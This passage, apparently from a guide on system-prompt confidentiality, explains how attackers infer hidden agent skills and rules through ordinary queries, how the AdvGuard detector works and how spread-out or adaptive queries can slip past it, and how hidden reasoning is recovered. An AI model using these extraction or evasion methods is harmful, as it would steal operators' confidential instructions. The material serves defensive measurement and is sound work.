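In practice, the prompt's wording can usually affect a reply, because the model can recite it. If the model would recite two texts differently, they don't lead to the same behavior, so the proof no longer applies. Yang and colleagues tested public applications and found that recitation is common.

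The shop therefore needs tests to support a claim about wording. It could make 200 copies of its prompt, randomly choose the phrasing of the ten sentences in each, and attack every copy with up to 1,000 queries. If no attack gets all ten phrasings right, the shop can say with 95% confidence that these attacks succeed less than 1.5% of the time. It should add that it expects customers to learn the rules.

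Whether this is worth claiming depends on what competitors want. One argument is that only the wording matters commercially, since anyone can learn a shop's refund rules by shopping there, while a good prompt takes expertise to write. Experiments by Tsai and colleagues test that argument fairly directly. The researchers attacked agents that use a hidden "skill", a package of instructions, reference data and small programs for a specialized job. Some companies charge for each task such an agent completes.

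The attacker sends only ordinary tasks and never asks about the hidden files. For each uncertain rule, the attacker's model designs a task on which different versions of the rule would give different results. For example, to learn whether a security agent sorts its findings by severity or by time, the attacker submits a minor event followed by a serious one and checks which comes first in the report. The attacker's model then writes its own version of the skill and uses further tasks to correct it.

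Tsai and colleagues reconstructed seven skills, using about 32 tasks for each, and tested the copies on new tasks. The copies provided 35.8% to 86.8% of the improvement that the original skills gave over no skill, depending on the model behind the service. Defenses against disclosing the files were on throughout. In the main comparison, letting the attacker also see the agent's tool activity hardly changed the result (87.0% instead of 86.8%).

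The evaluation used only five new tasks, so the percentages are rough. Tsai and colleagues also chose skills that clearly improved performance, and a skill that adds little would be less worth stealing. But the results are good evidence that a competitor can get much of the benefit of a hidden instruction without having its text.

Patsakis and colleagues found a similar pattern among published and leaked prompts. The prompts of two coding agents, Devin and Amp, had an embedding similarity of 0.915 but shared only about 1% of their five-word sequences. This evidence is weaker because embedding similarity mostly reflects the topic.

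So the argument that only the wording matters seems wrong for most products. It makes more sense for a company that sells prompts as texts, or for a prompt that quotes a confidential document. Neither case applies to the support assistant, and a rival who knows its rules could write a new 300-word prompt in an afternoon.

### What detectors of suspicious queries add

Operators can also watch for customers who seem to be probing the prompt. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, describe a detector called AdvGuard, which checks each message before the model receives it:

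1. A classifier scores the message for signs of prompt extraction and blocks it if the score is too high.
2. If the message passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier message in the session, provided that the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rephrasing a request builds up a large group of linked messages.
3. Once a group has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether it is unusually large and closely linked. If it is, a small neural network looks at the pattern of links and decides whether to block the rest of the session.

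AdvGuard was tested on five collections of ordinary requests mixed with queries from four attacks, with nine ordinary requests for every attack query. It detected between 91.1% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. In tests with realistic conversations, it detected every attack query and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of the ordinary ones. Its first step alone detected only 69% of the attack queries in those conversations, so looking at groups of messages helps a lot.

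They also let two attacks adapt to AdvGuard's refusals. On four small open-weight models, the share of prompts recovered exactly fell from 73–95% to at most 1%. Partial leakage remained. For one attack on Qwen 2.5, overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) fell from 0.94 to 0.52.

A false-alarm rate of 3.4% can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 came from an attacker, the shop would get about 34 false alarms for every attack query it caught. Some of those would lock real customers out of their conversations.

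AdvGuard would probably miss the attack on the refund ceiling. Five questions about refunds don't look like prompt extraction, and they are too few to form a group of 30. The attack by Tsai and colleagues needs about 32 ordinary tasks, so it might finish before the third step could stop it, though nobody seems to have tested AdvGuard against it. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

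One advantage of AdvGuard is that its refusals reveal nothing new about the hidden instruction. It never reads the instruction or the model's replies, so its refusals depend only on what the attacker sent. If a filter compares replies with the instruction, its refusals can reveal information about the instruction.

But a detector can't replace a leakage budget. It reduces how many replies an attacker can expect to get, but each reply can still leak as much as before. Suppose the assistant holds the shop's random six-digit staff code and gives yes/no answers, and a detector has a 10% chance of blocking the attacker at each question. Attackers get nine answers on average. A fixed limit of nine answers would keep the chance of guessing the code below 0.1%. With the detector, about 12% of attackers get at least 20 answers, which can be enough to reveal the whole code. An attacker with ten accounts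 can expect 90 answers in total.

The operator can still use a detector to make attacks slower and more expensive. A confidentiality claim can cite test results that include the detector's effect, as long as the tested attackers knew about the detector and could adapt to it. To claim an upper bound on total leakage, the operator needs a fixed limit on the number of replies and a limit on how much each reply can leak. Nayan and colleagues say that lower measured leakage doesn't establish formal confidentiality.

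### When to measure again

An upper bound by construction holds as long as the system works the way the proof assumes, so it goes out of date much less easily than test results. For example, the claim about the access key still holds if the model changes, but not if a new prompt includes the key.

Each new model needs its own test, because leakage in the planted-secret tests varied so widely between models that one model's figure is a poor predictor of another's. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* found that decoders trained on one model partly work on others, so attackers may not have to start over when the model changes.

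Prompts also change a lot. Patsakis and colleagues compared the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Each new release added or removed an average of 1,319 words for Sonnet and 1,424 for Opus, counting a replaced word twice. The prompts are now about 3,000 words long. The tests of differently worded secrecy instructions showed that even a small edit can matter. Patsakis and colleagues recommend running automatic tests whenever a prompt changes, and an operator could include a leakage test.

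The operator should also retest when the service starts to reveal more to attackers, such as token probabilities or reasoning. Both made attacks much faster in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments.

Attackers may see reasoning that the operator believes is hidden. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning almost word for word in up to 66.4% of cases on open-weight models. An operator whose confidentiality claim assumes hidden reasoning should state that assumption and check it as new attacks appear.

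Finally, someone may build a stronger decoder. The operator can keep the replies from old tests and run the new decoder on them without sending more queries. But attackers can keep old replies too. If the new decoder shows that those replies leaked more than the budget allows, the operator has to replace the secret.
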